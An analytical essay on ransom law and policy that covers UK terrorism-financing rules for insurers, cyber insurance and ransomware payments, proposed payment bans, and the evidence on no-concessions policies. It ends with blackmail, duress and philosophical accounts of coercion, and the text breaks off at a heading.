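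On the wording of section 17A, the opposite can also happen. If an ordinary gang had falsely claimed to be terrorists, the charity could still commit an offence by paying it, but the insurer would not commit one by reimbursing the charity, because the demand had no terrorist purpose. The insurer probably still wouldn't reimburse the charity, since policies usually exclude ransoms that the policyholder paid illegally.

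The official notes to the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*, which created the offence, explain that "insurance contract" includes reinsurance. This matters because insurers pass much of their risk to one another. Directors, managers and similar officers are also guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. A director who knew nothing about a claim could therefore be convicted for failing to set up proper checks. The maximum sentence is fourteen years in prison, and the court can order forfeiture of the amount the insurer paid.

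### The doubt it was meant to end

Section 17 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* already prohibited arrangements that make money available to someone who may use it for terrorism. It was unclear whether this covered an insurer that reimbursed a ransom after it was paid, which Kilgour called the "grey area" of section 17. By then the terrorists already had the ransom, and the insurer's money went to an employer who would not spend it on terrorism. Prosecutors could have argued that the policy was the arrangement, but an insurer that sold it a year before the kidnapping would have had no particular ransom to be suspicious about.

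The Home Office's *Overarching Impact Assessment for the Counter Terrorism and Security Act 2015* (2015) cited this lack of clarity as the reason for the new offence. Ministers feared that people would be more willing to pay terrorists if they expected an insurer to reimburse them. The Home Office said there was no suggestion that British insurers had been reimbursing terrorist ransoms, and Lloyd's said in *New UK Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill impacting insurers and reinsurers* (2014) that it knew of no such payment by its underwriters.

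Many in the industry therefore thought the offence unnecessary. The insurer Hiscox welcomed the bill, but pointed out in *Terrorism legislation* (2014) that its policies already excluded illegally paid ransoms. The law firm HFW was more critical, arguing in *UK Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill* (2014) that governments, rather than insured companies, were usually the source of the ransoms that Islamic State received. It also called the phrase "partly for the purposes of terrorism" unhelpfully vague and asked Parliament to use the test from the existing offences, which is whether the money may be used for terrorism. Parliament kept the phrase, which is still hard to apply to a gang that wants money for itself but gives a proscribed organisation a share in return for safe passage.

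HFW also worried that insurers might no longer be able to pay the negotiator's fees in a terrorist kidnapping. The better reading is that they can, because the policyholder pays those fees to an adviser and not in response to the kidnappers' demand.

Another objection was that customers would buy their insurance abroad. The government estimated that British insurers earned between £60 million and £160 million a year in kidnap premiums. When the opposition spokesman David Hanson raised this in the Commons, the minister James Brokenshire replied that kidnap cover was a small part of the insurers' business and that their policies already excluded terrorist ransoms (Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Debate* (2014)). He added that insurers could not avoid the offence by paying through an overseas company with links to the UK.

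That answer did not cover foreign insurers with no such links, which British police would find hard to pursue even though the offence has no territorial limit. The Home Office could only encourage other countries to pass similar laws. But Shortland's research gives reason to doubt that much business would leave, because insurers outside Lloyd's lack the information they need to set prices. Keatinge warned that if business left London, the authorities would lose the intelligence insurers pass on. He also warned that insurers might instead stop covering dangerous regions, leaving employees there unprotected. He added that terrorists commit only about 2% of kidnappings and that few of those victims are insured, so the offence was unlikely to do much good or harm.

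### Can an insurer get official consent?

The defences for people who act with official consent apply to offences under "any of sections 15 to 18". Parliament wrote that phrase before section 17A existed, but it almost certainly includes section 17A, which comes between sections 17 and 18. Section 22 in *Part III Terrorist Property* uses the same phrase to set the fourteen-year maximum sentence, so the section 17A offence would have no penalty if the phrase left it out.

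The National Crime Agency's consent procedure may not suit an insurer. Section 21ZA of the *Terrorism Act 2000* requires applicants to disclose a suspicion that the money in the transaction is terrorist property. A ransom going to terrorists fits that description, but an insurer's own money hardly does when it is reimbursing a charity whose nurse is already home. The Home Office has said that insurers with reason to suspect a terrorist ransom must get the agency's consent before they pay, so officials evidently think the procedure works for insurers. An insurer would be safer with a police officer's express consent under section 21(1), which contains no requirement about terrorist property.

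### Italy bans the policy itself

Italy's insurance code of 2005 prohibits insurance against kidnapping ransoms and voids any such contract. The ban applies whether the kidnappers are terrorists or ordinary criminals. It complements the 1991 law that freezes the assets of a victim's family, since an insured family could otherwise borrow the ransom and repay the loan from the insurance payout.

A British insurer may sell the policy, though it must refuse some claims, so it still has a reason to send a negotiator as soon as someone disappears. An Italian family gets no insurance money and no negotiator from an insurer. If Shortland is right that insurers restrain ransoms, Italy has given up that restraint, and families who evade the freeze may pay more than they need to. The Italian rule is better if the prospect of reimbursement makes people pay.

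### Does cyber insurance make ransomware worse?

Most cyber insurance policies cover ransomware payments and the cost of restoring computer systems. According to Simmons & Simmons, the victim must usually notify the authorities and get the insurer's written consent before paying. Section 17A applies to these claims too, but most attackers seem to want only money, so an insurer with no evidence of a terrorist link can usually pay without committing that offence.

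Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, provide some of the best evidence on how insurance affects payments. They studied attacks on companies between 2019 and the start of 2023, using the records of the Dutch police and of a firm that helps victims to recover. Insured victims paid more often and paid much more:

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share that paid | 44% | 24% |
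| Average ransom, among those that paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |
| Total paid | €23.4 million | €10.0 million |

Insured companies were a fifth of the victims in the table but paid 70% of the money. They may have differed in other ways, such as size, so the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for the victim's revenue, its backups, whether the attackers stole data and whether the victim hired the recovery firm. The model treats a ransom as two decisions, first whether to pay and then how much. In this model, insurance made no significant difference to whether a victim paid. Among victims that paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable victims without it.

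The first result may understate the effect of insurance. Victims that hired the recovery firm were much more likely to pay, and insurers often arrange for customers to hire such firms. If insurance leads victims to the firm and the firm's help makes payment easier, part of the firm's estimated effect in the model is due to insurance. Companies may also call in a recovery firm when an attack is already so bad that they will have to pay.

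The second result is firmer, but only 33 insured victims paid, and the margin of error runs from about 1.6 to 4.9 times. Companies with especially valuable data may also be more likely to buy insurance, and would pay more even without it. Still, attackers have a plausible reason to charge insured victims more. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports that Meurs, a Dutch police officer, found in his doctoral research that attackers search a victim's files for an insurance policy soon after breaking in. A hacker may be able to read the policy, including its payout limit, while a kidnapper would have to guess whether a hostage is insured.

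Experts disagree about whether insurance makes victims more likely to pay, according to *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals. Insurance can reimburse the ransom, but it can also pay for specialists who restore the files without one. MacColl and colleagues, in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, concluded that people had overstated how far criminals single out insured organisations. They still thought insurers could do much more to limit payments, for instance by rewarding recovery firms that treat paying as a last resort.

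Cyber insurers have not developed the discipline that Shortland found at Lloyd's. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), she says that cyber insurers paid the first, small ransoms without question because they wanted their customers back in business, and that ransoms then kept growing. Delay is expensive for cyber insurers because they may also be covering the victim's lost income. In the Dutch data, victims that paid negotiated for about 25 hours on average, while the owners of the *Longchamp* held out for 51 days.

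Shortland, Keatinge and MacColl brought together 25 specialists in kidnap and cyber insurance to ask whether cyber insurers could copy kidnap insurers. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that cyber insurers had not agreed on minimum security standards for customers or on how to negotiate, and that they competed too fiercely to put the common good first. The specialists doubted that kidnap negotiators' methods would work against hackers. A hacker who has stolen a company's files can keep a copy after the company pays, while a kidnapper who releases a hostage has nothing left to ransom.

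## Do bans on paying reduce kidnapping and ransomware?

There is fairly good evidence that giving in to kidnappers encourages more kidnapping, but nobody has shown that a legal ban on paying ransoms reduces it. The evidence about ransomware is weaker still, because the few bans in force are recent and cover only public bodies. Governments that ban payments therefore rely mainly on the argument that criminals will stop targeting victims who never pay.

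### The British ban

The British government proposed its ban in January 2025. Its policy was already that government departments should not use taxpayers' money to pay ransoms. The ban would extend this to the rest of the public sector and to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power stations. In a statement recorded in Hansard (2025), the government said the ban would show criminals that there was "no financial gain in disrupting the core of our economy".

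The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of survey respondents supported the ban, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Only 233 people and organisations answered, and they chose to take part, so the survey doesn't represent the country. Their answers about deterrence were also guesses about how criminals would react.

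The plan that ministers announced on 3 December 2026 keeps the ban but weakens the two proposals that went with it:

| | 2025 proposals | December 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not pay | Public bodies and operators of regulated critical infrastructure | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure |
| What other victims must do about a payment | Tell the government before paying, so that officials can advise against it or block it | Tell the government within 24 hours after paying |
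| Who must report an attack | Potentially every victim | Medium and large organisations |

According to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*, medium and large organisations (as defined in the Companies Act 2006) would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. Smaller businesses could report voluntarily, as more than 300 did in the past year.

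The government has not explained why it left out the requirement to give notice before paying. Only 47% of respondents had supported applying it to everyone outside the ban. Some asked how long officials would take to decide whether to block a payment, which would matter to a victim with a two-day deadline.

Much of the ban's scope is uncertain. Ministers have not yet published the National Security Bill that would create it, and the National Cyber Action Plan, which should contain more detail, is due later in December 2026. The UK classes thirteen sectors as critical infrastructure, including communications, but CircleID notes that the government has not established which internet providers, cloud companies and data centres the ban would cover. Citing the BBC, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the ban would also apply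 when attackers steal data without locking files, and that organisations that paid could face fines.

### State bans and reporting duties elsewhere

North Carolina was the first American state to ban its public bodies from paying. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Various Technology Regulations* forbids state agencies and local governments to pay attackers who have encrypted their data, or even to communicate with them, and requires them to consult the state's technology department instead. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, told The Record that the law takes the decision about paying "off the table". But the law firm Connell Foley points out that victims who never intend to pay may still want to talk to the attackers, to learn what data was taken and to gain time to secure the network.

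Under Florida's 2022 law, a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand" (Florida Senate, *Ransomware incident compliance*, 2023). The law does not forbid them to talk to the attackers. Tennessee also restricts payments by public bodies, but American law generally leaves private companies free to pay (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024).

Ohio's compromise, in force since 30 September 2025, allows a local government to pay a ransom only if its legislative body formally approves the payment and gives its reasons in a resolution (Ohio Revised Code, 2025). A city council can still pay to restore its emergency phone system, but its members have to defend the decision to voters.

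Other governments have focused on finding out who pays. Since May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransomware payments within 72 hours. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report payments within 24 hours. The National Governors Association's *The State of Ransomware* explains that this duty cannot take effect until the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has written detailed rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rules and set a new target of May 2026.

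These reporting duties mainly give governments figures they currently lack. They do not stop anyone from paying, though they may discourage some companies that would be embarrassed to admit it.

### When should a ban deter attackers?

Suppose it costs a gang $20,000 to attack an organisation, counting its time, its tools and the risk of arrest, and that victims who pay hand over $200,000. The gang makes money on average if

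*chance of payment × ransom > cost of the attack*.

With these numbers, attacks are profitable as long as more than 10% of victims pay. In the Dutch police data on insured and uninsured companies, about 28% did. If 25% pay, the gang can expect $50,000 from each attack, for a profit of $30,000. The table shows how different bans would change that:

| | Chance of payment | Expected ransom | Expected profit |
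|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 25% | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| The gang knows the victim is under a ban, and the victim obeys it | 0% | $0 | –$20,000 |
| The ban covers a fifth of possible victims, but the gang can't tell which | 20% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| The gang knows the victim is under a ban, but half of those who would have paid still pay secretly | 12.5% | $25,000 | $5,000 |

The ban deters the gang only in the second row. In the third row, the gang earns less but keeps attacking everyone, so the organisations under the ban suffer just as many attacks and can no longer pay to end them. Indiscriminate attacks would stop being profitable only if the ban covered more than 60% of possible victims.

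A British ban could not come close to that, because most ransomware gangs work internationally. In early 2025, 38 people, including security chiefs, insurers and officials, attended a separate RUSI workshop on the proposals. According to Zorz, participants said British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total. If they are 5%, and the ban covers a fifth of them, it covers 1% of a gang's possible victims. The average chance of payment would then fall from 25% to 24.75%.

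The ban could still protect hospitals and councils if gangs deliberately avoided them. But some participants thought this unlikely because most attackers are opportunistic. They look for any vulnerable computer system and find out whose it is after they have broken in. By then the gang has spent most of its $20,000, so even a small chance of payment may justify locking the files.

A gang would also find it hard to avoid every victim the ban covers. The government will tell infrastructure operators that they are covered but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. Martin asked a government spokesperson why the ban would deter gangs that did not know which victims it covered, and got no answer. The problem is smaller for hospitals and schools, because they are obviously public bodies. Companies outside the ban could falsely claim to be covered, which might help them at first, but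 gangs would soon learn to ignore the claim, even from companies that were covered.

The fourth row of the table shows why enforcement matters. Kev Breen of the security company Immersive warned in Professional Security that an organisation that could recover quickly only by paying might "pay and simply not report it". Suppose a port operator would lose £10 million from a long shutdown and the gang wants £1 million. A £2 million fine would not deter the operator even if it was sure to be caught. If the operator paid secretly, the gang could demand more money by threatening to reveal the payment. Harsher penalties would deter more operators, but they would punish the victims of a crime, and a fine on a hospital would take money from its patients.

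Exemptions are another difficulty. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the UK ban would have "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. Few people would want a ban that left a city without clean water, but attackers might respond to exemptions by doing more damage so that their victims qualify, according to a commentary published by Mondaq. A bill that Pennsylvania's senate passed in 2022 would have allowed payment if the governor declared a disaster emergency, StateScoop reported, which would have given gangs that knew of the rule a reason to cause a disaster.

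If gangs do recognise which victims can't pay, they may attack others instead. A private company outside the British ban would still be worth $30,000 to the gang in the example. Respondents to the Home Office's consultation similarly worried that the proposed notice scheme would push attacks towards organisations it left out. Moving attacks from hospitals to furniture makers might still save lives, but it would not reduce ransomware.

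A ban that applied to everyone would solve this problem, and economic theory gives some support for one. In *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, Debabrata Dey and Atanu Lahiri model a series of attacks on several firms, each of which must decide whether to pay. As with the Somali ransoms, each payment also puts other potential victims at risk. Economists often recommend taxing activities that harm others, such as pollution. Dey and Lahiri find that a tax on ransoms could work if attackers don't adapt to it, but that attackers who do adapt might respond in a way that makes victims more willing to pay. For example, if victims faced a 50% tax on ransoms, a gang could lower its demands until they paid no more in total than before. Dey and Lahiri conclude that a ban may be the only remedy if attackers adapt in this way.

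Dey and Lahiri based their conclusion on a mathematical model, with no data on actual bans. An earlier version of their work, *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, gave a more mixed answer, finding that a ban reduces the harm in some cases but not in others.

Even a ban that eventually worked would probably hurt people first. Gangs would not know whether victims would obey it, and the obvious way to find out is to attack some. IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* reports that the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group at the American Institute for Security and Technology, opposed an immediate national ban for similar reasons. It said most organisations were unprepared to recover from an attack, especially in health care, education and government, and that some small businesses might not survive a long disruption. On this view, governments should help organisations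 improve their defences before banning payments. The British plan includes £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with their security, but most of the organisations under the ban are public bodies or large companies, which will have to rely on other funding, such as the £154 million for national cyber defences in the latest Budget.

Better defences also help by raising the cost of an attack, which a ban does not do. Criminals are trying to lower that cost. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* says that gangs now supply ready-made ransomware to people without advanced technical skills, and the law firm Goodwin, in *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, expects AI to make attacks more effective. If the cost in the example fell from $20,000 to $5,000, attacks would be profitable with only 3% of victims paying.

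### Does refusing to pay reduce kidnapping?

Governments have refused to pay kidnappers for much longer than they have banned ransomware payments, so there is more evidence about kidnapping. Most of this evidence concerns no-concessions policies, under which a government commits to giving hostage-takers nothing. Such a policy differs from a legal ban. The American one binds only the government, and families have often paid.

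The strongest evidence for refusing concessions comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, then modeled the number of terrorist kidnappings associated with each group. Their model allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to change abruptly, as it might when a new terrorist group appears. They estimate that between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26% to 57%.

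These effects are large and appear in all three groups of countries. But the researchers could not assign concessions at random, so they can't rule out other explanations. A terrorist group that is good at kidnapping may both win more concessions and take more hostages, and a collapsing state makes both easier. The study also measures what happened after terrorists won concessions, not what happened after a country banned paying. Even if concessions do cause kidnappings, a ban helps only to the extent that it prevents concessions.

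*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the American think tank New America, reached a different conclusion by comparing nationalities. The researchers used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. France, which has paid ransoms, had 143 hostages, while the UK, which strictly refuses, had 137. This comparison is fairer than most because the two countries have similar populations. The United States had the most hostages, 225, but it has about five times as many people as either country.

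These figures don't account for how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places. If more British than French people worked in Iraq, for example, similar totals would mean that each British worker was less likely to be kidnapped, as we would expect if refusing concessions deterred kidnappers. The database doesn't show whether this was the case, because it counts only people who were kidnapped.

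Both studies could also be right. Kidnappers who stop a car may not know the passengers' nationalities until they have taken them. If a French ransom encourages a gang to seize any Westerner it can find, France's payments endanger British travellers as much as French ones. The two countries would then have similar numbers of hostages, but there would still be fewer kidnappings if France stopped paying. The third row of the ransomware table describes a similar situation, in which the list is secret.

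New America has much clearer evidence about what happens to hostages after they are taken. Among those held by jihadist groups, the share who were freed varied greatly by nationality:

| Nationality | Share freed |
|---|---|
| European Union, excluding the UK | 81% |
| British | 33% |
| American | 25% |

Some of this difference must come from the groups' hatred of the United States and Britain, whose armed forces were fighting them. But the difference also appears among hostages held by the same group. In Syria, Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages but murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. Similarly, 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database came after France's government resolved in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Some of those hostages died because of the rescue attempts, so not all of the deaths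 resulted from refusing to pay.

A no-concessions policy therefore probably makes things worse for people who have already been kidnapped. Its defenders can accept this and still argue that it saves a larger number of people from being kidnapped at all. That argument depends on how well the policy deters kidnappers, which is the effect researchers find hardest to measure.

Brian Jenkins has studied the question since 1972, when the State Department asked the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for advice on hostage negotiations. His team examined cases in nine countries and found little correlation between how governments negotiated and whether more kidnappings followed. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) explains why refusing concessions might not deter kidnappers. They may not have heard of the policy, or may not believe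 it. They have had some reason to doubt it, since the United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Some kidnappers also want things the American government can't withhold, such as publicity, a human shield against air strikes, or a ransom from somebody else.

In the model, these kidnappers gain something from the crime even if nobody pays. If publicity alone makes a kidnapping worthwhile to them, they will take hostages even when there is no chance of payment. A ban should therefore work better against people who want only money, as most ransomware gangs do. But existing laws mainly target terrorists, who often want something else as well.

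Jenkins thinks that what happens to the kidnappers matters most. He finds that kidnapping declines where police catch kidnappers and break up their gangs. Brandt and colleagues found that deaths among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, which they attributed to the large share of religious fundamentalists. The two findings are compatible, because a group can survive the deaths of some members, and people willing to die for a cause may fear prison less than ordinary criminals do.

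Jenkins believes that the American government should not pay ransoms, though he has worked on cases in which families or companies did. Besides deterring kidnappers, the no-concessions policy is also meant to keep money from terrorists and prevent them from using hostages to get convicted prisoners released. Those reasons would remain even if refusing had no effect on the number of kidnappings.

### Are fewer ransomware victims paying?

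In April 2026 a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that there was no authoritative estimate of how many ransomware victims pay, because so many attacks go unreported. In the same answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026), he said that recent industry reports suggested a decline. The American response firm Coveware, for example, has reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019, compared with 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients may differ from victims in general, but changes in its clientele are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

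Nearly all of these victims were private organisations that were free to pay unless sanctions or terrorism laws prohibited it. Payment rates can therefore fall a long way without a ban. The fall is probably because more victims have good backups and fewer trust criminals to delete stolen data. Attacks have continued, as the model would predict if they cost little, since in the example a gang still makes a profit when 23% of victims pay.

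Narayan also said that 52% of British businesses have a rule or policy against paying ransoms. A company that intends not to pay may change its mind when its systems are down and customers are leaving, and attackers know it can drop its own policy quickly. The best argument for a legal ban is that a victim cannot waive it under pressure.

There appears to be no published study of whether the American state bans have reduced attacks. Researchers could compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida, before and after the bans, with attacks in similar states that still allow payment. This would be difficult because each state has few recorded attacks a year and victims often keep them quiet. Florida also requires its public bodies to report an attack within 12 hours, according to Connell Foley. For example, if attacks there fell by a fifth but the share reported doubled, the official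 figures would rise by 60%.

Britain will have the same problem if it introduces its ban and its reporting duty together. It could instead require reports for a year before the ban begins, which would give researchers a reliable count to compare with later ones. The drawback is that hospitals and councils could still legally pay ransoms during that year.

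## What separates a ransom from a lawful settlement?

Any law against paying ransoms has to allow lawful settlements, because companies routinely pay people to drop complaints. Judges tell the two apart mainly by what each side was entitled to do before the bargaining began. They do this in criminal cases to decide whether a demand was blackmail, and in civil cases to decide whether to enforce an agreement.

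### When is a demand "unwarranted"?

A solicitor's letter that says "pay within fourteen days or we will sue" comes close to blackmail under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*. It makes a demand with a view to gain and threatens something unpleasant, and English courts have long accepted that the "menaces" required for the offence need not involve violence. The letter is lawful only because the demand must also be unwarranted to count as blackmail, as *Blackmail*, a guide on a criminal barrister's website, explains.

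Whether a demand is unwarranted depends on what the person making it believed. A sacked chef who sincerely but wrongly thinks a restaurant owes him £8,000 in wages can demand the money and threaten to sue. He believes he has reasonable grounds for the demand and that a lawsuit is a proper way to press it, so he is not a blackmailer even if he loses in court. The test for financing terrorism is objective, so a sincere belief would not protect someone accused of it.

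The chef also has to believe that his *method* is proper. In *R v Harvey* (1981), the defendants had paid a man £20,000 for cannabis that turned out to be worthless. They kidnapped his wife and child and threatened terrible violence unless he returned the money. They may well have thought he owed it to them, but the Court of Appeal held that nobody can believe a threat is proper if they know that carrying it out would be a crime. A kidnapper who is owed money is therefore still a blackmailer, and paying him is paying a ransom.

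Under section 21, it does not matter who would carry out the threat, so a gang's spokesman commits blackmail by warning that his associates will publish the files. Section 34 of the same Act limits "gain" and "loss" to money and other property. Someone who takes a hostage only to get a prisoner released is therefore probably not a blackmailer, though he commits the separate crime of hostage-taking.

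### The American claim of right

American courts face a similar question in extortion cases when a defendant raises a "claim of right", arguing that the threat was not wrongful because the money was due.

The leading case is *United States v. Enmons* (1973), about striking electrical workers accused of firing rifles at a power company's transformers and blowing up a substation. Prosecutors charged them under the Hobbs Act, the federal extortion statute. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply, though the violence was still a crime under state law. The Court reasoned that obtaining property is "wrongful" only if the person has no lawful claim to it, and the strikers wanted higher pay for real work.

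If every defendant could use that reasoning, a lender could break a borrower's legs to collect a debt without committing federal extortion. Lower courts have avoided this result by largely confining *Enmons* to labour disputes, so elsewhere a valid debt does not normally excuse a threat of violence.

Claim of right matters more when someone threatens a person's finances or reputation. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a woman who said she was the entertainer Bill Cosby's daughter had threatened to sell her story to a tabloid unless he paid her $40 million. The federal appeals court in New York said that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no plausible claim to the money, or if the threat has no connection to that claim. A private club may therefore threaten to post a list of members who have not paid their dues, because they owe the money and the list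 reveals only the debt. The court upheld the woman's conviction because she had no plausible right to $40 million, even if Cosby was her father.

Suppose a customer owes a builder £5,000 and refuses to pay. The table shows how the two approaches would probably treat four threats:

| The builder threatens to | English blackmail law | American federal approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | Lawful | Lawful |
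| Tell other builders that the customer does not pay | Lawful if the builder believes this is a proper way to collect the debt | Lawful, because the threat concerns the debt |
| Tell the customer's wife about an affair | Probably blackmail, because few people would believe this is proper | Probably extortion, because the affair has no connection to the debt |
| Break the customer's legs | Blackmail | Extortion, despite the debt |

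English and American courts reach much the same results for different reasons. An English jury has to decide what was in the builder's mind, while an American court looks more at the claim and its connection to the threat. The difference would matter if the builder honestly believed it was proper to mention the affair, because an English jury that believed him would have to acquit.

American courts are particularly reluctant to treat a threat to sue as extortion. In *United States v. Pendergraft* (2002), a federal appeals court held that threatening to sue a county was not "wrongful" under the Hobbs Act, even though the defendants planned to rely on false evidence. Courts have other ways to punish litigants who lie, and few people would negotiate a settlement if a weak claim could send them to prison.

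### When a lawful threat undoes an agreement

Contract law lets a person get out of an agreement made under duress, meaning illegitimate pressure that left them with no reasonable alternative and caused them to agree. (Duress as a defence to a crime, which Chiquita tried to claim, is a separate doctrine.) A threat to do something unlawful is nearly always illegitimate, so a gang that sued a hospital for the unpaid balance of a ransom would lose.

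Ransoms are harder to tell from settlements when the threat is lawful. The UK Supreme Court considered such a threat in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a small family business that earned almost all its income from selling the airline's tickets. By 2012, many of the airline's agents were suing, or threatening to sue, for commission they said it owed them. That September, the airline lawfully gave notice that it was ending its agents' contracts, and offered Times Travel a new one if it gave up its claims for past commission. According to the Supreme Court's case summary, the agency signed, then sued for the money in 2014. It won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal.

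Times Travel lost again in the Supreme Court. All five judges accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but thought this would be rare in business. Lord Hodge, for the majority, found that English courts had recognised such duress in only two kinds of case.

A settlement can be set aside when one side uses knowledge of a crime to get a benefit for itself. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes (written promises to pay). The bank hinted to the father that his son might be prosecuted and transported for life, and the father agreed to cover the debt and mortgaged his property. The House of Lords set the agreement aside. The bank had lost money and was free to report the forgery, but it had used the father's fear for his son to make him pay a debt that was not his.

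In the other, someone who already faces a legal claim uses disreputable means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes them give up the claim. This happened in *Borrelli v Ting* (2010). The liquidators winding up Akai Holdings, a collapsed electronics company, needed shareholders to approve a plan to fund their work. James Henry Ting, the former chairman, controlled enough shares to block it. He withheld information he had a duty to provide, and used a forged document and false evidence to oppose the plan. With a court deadline approaching, the liquidators promised not to pursue him if he dropped his opposition. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, held that the promise did not bind them and said that Ting, by withdrawing his opposition, "did no more than he should have done from the outset".

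A shipping case, *The Cenk K* (2012), followed the same pattern without any forgery. Shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China by hiring the ship to someone else. They promised to find another ship and pay full compensation, so the customer did not look for a ship itself. Once it was too late to look, the owners offered a replacement only if the customer gave up its claims for the delay. Arbitrators found this was duress, and the High Court agreed.

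The airline had not behaved like that. Times Travel was vulnerable because it had built its business around one supplier, and the airline was entitled to stop supplying it. Lord Burrows agreed with the result, but he thought the agency could have won if the airline had deliberately made it more vulnerable and had not genuinely believed it had a defence to the commission claims. But Times Travel had not shown that the airline acted in bad faith. Lord Hodge thought even bad faith would not have been enough, because English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and does not undo contracts merely because one side was much stronger.

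The majority's rule gives businesses certainty, but it means a large company that knows it owes money can threaten to stop trading with a small creditor, who may then have to write off the debt. Lord Burrows's test would catch that behaviour if the company had also worsened the creditor's position, but it would lead to more trials about what executives privately believed.

A party can therefore sometimes escape a settlement even if each side gave up something it was legally free to do. Ting was free, at least in form, to vote his shares, but the liquidators could escape the agreement because of how he had made them need his vote.

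### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what makes a proposal a threat. The usual answer is that a threat would leave you worse off than some baseline if you refused, while an offer would leave you better off than that baseline if you accepted. The baseline is the situation used for comparison. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces most modern work on the subject to a 1969 essay on coercion by the American philosopher Robert Nozick.

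Nozick considered two baselines for judging whether a proposal is a threat, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. They usually give the same answer. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat by either baseline, because he would not normally shoot you and has no right to.

The two baselines give different answers in Nozick's example of a slave whose owner beats him every day. One evening the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, since the slave can avoid a beating he would otherwise get. Compared with what the slave is entitled to, it is a threat, because nobody may beat him at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

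The avocado packer in Michoacán is in a similar position. If the cartel has attacked trucks on that road for years, paying $500 a month to be left alone makes the packer better off than usual. The packer is still paying under threat, because it was always entitled to use the road. Without the second baseline, what the packer is entitled to, extortion would count as a service once criminals had kept it up long enough.

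Alan Wertheimer replied in *Coercion* (1987) that whether a proposal coerces someone depends mainly on whether the person making it has a right to do what they propose, rather than on what normally happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that he still thought several baselines were useful, and that the choice among them depended on what was at issue. Comparing the task with the beating can show whether the slave should accept, but whether his promise binds him depends on what the owner had a right to do.

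This fits the law well. Times Travel had no right to a new contract, so the airline's terms were a poor offer rather than a threat. A company that faces a good legal claim has no right to have it dropped, so a proposal to drop it for money is also an offer.

In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman objected to accounts like Wertheimer's. Coercion is wrong, he argued, because it undermines freedom, so we should be able to recognise it before deciding who has which rights. Otherwise people who disagree about rights will also disagree about who is being coerced, and calling something coercive will add nothing to the argument. He suggested looking instead at whether the person making the proposal had prevented the other from being in a better position. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island and then offers him a bad job there. A second factory owner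 on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thought only the kidnapper coerces the worker, though the second owner may exploit him.

That distinction helps to explain *Borrelli* and *The Cenk K*, where the stronger party had caused the weakness it exploited. It works less well for a person who threatens to sue. The chef who demands his wages causes the restaurant's trouble, in the sense that it would face no lawsuit without him, but he has a right to cause it.

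The "subtraction baseline" of Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, runs into the same difficulty. It compares a proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, uses a merchant who raises prices to show why Frankfurt rejected the normal course of events as a baseline. The customers are worse off than they were last week, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer, since without the merchant they would have nothing to buy. Frankfurt's method also gives the right answer in the slave's case, because without the owner there would be no beatings. But without the chef there would be no lawsuit, so the method makes his lawful letter look like a threat. The letter is a threat in ordinary English, but we have to return to what he is entitled to in order to explain why he may make it.

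### The puzzle of blackmail

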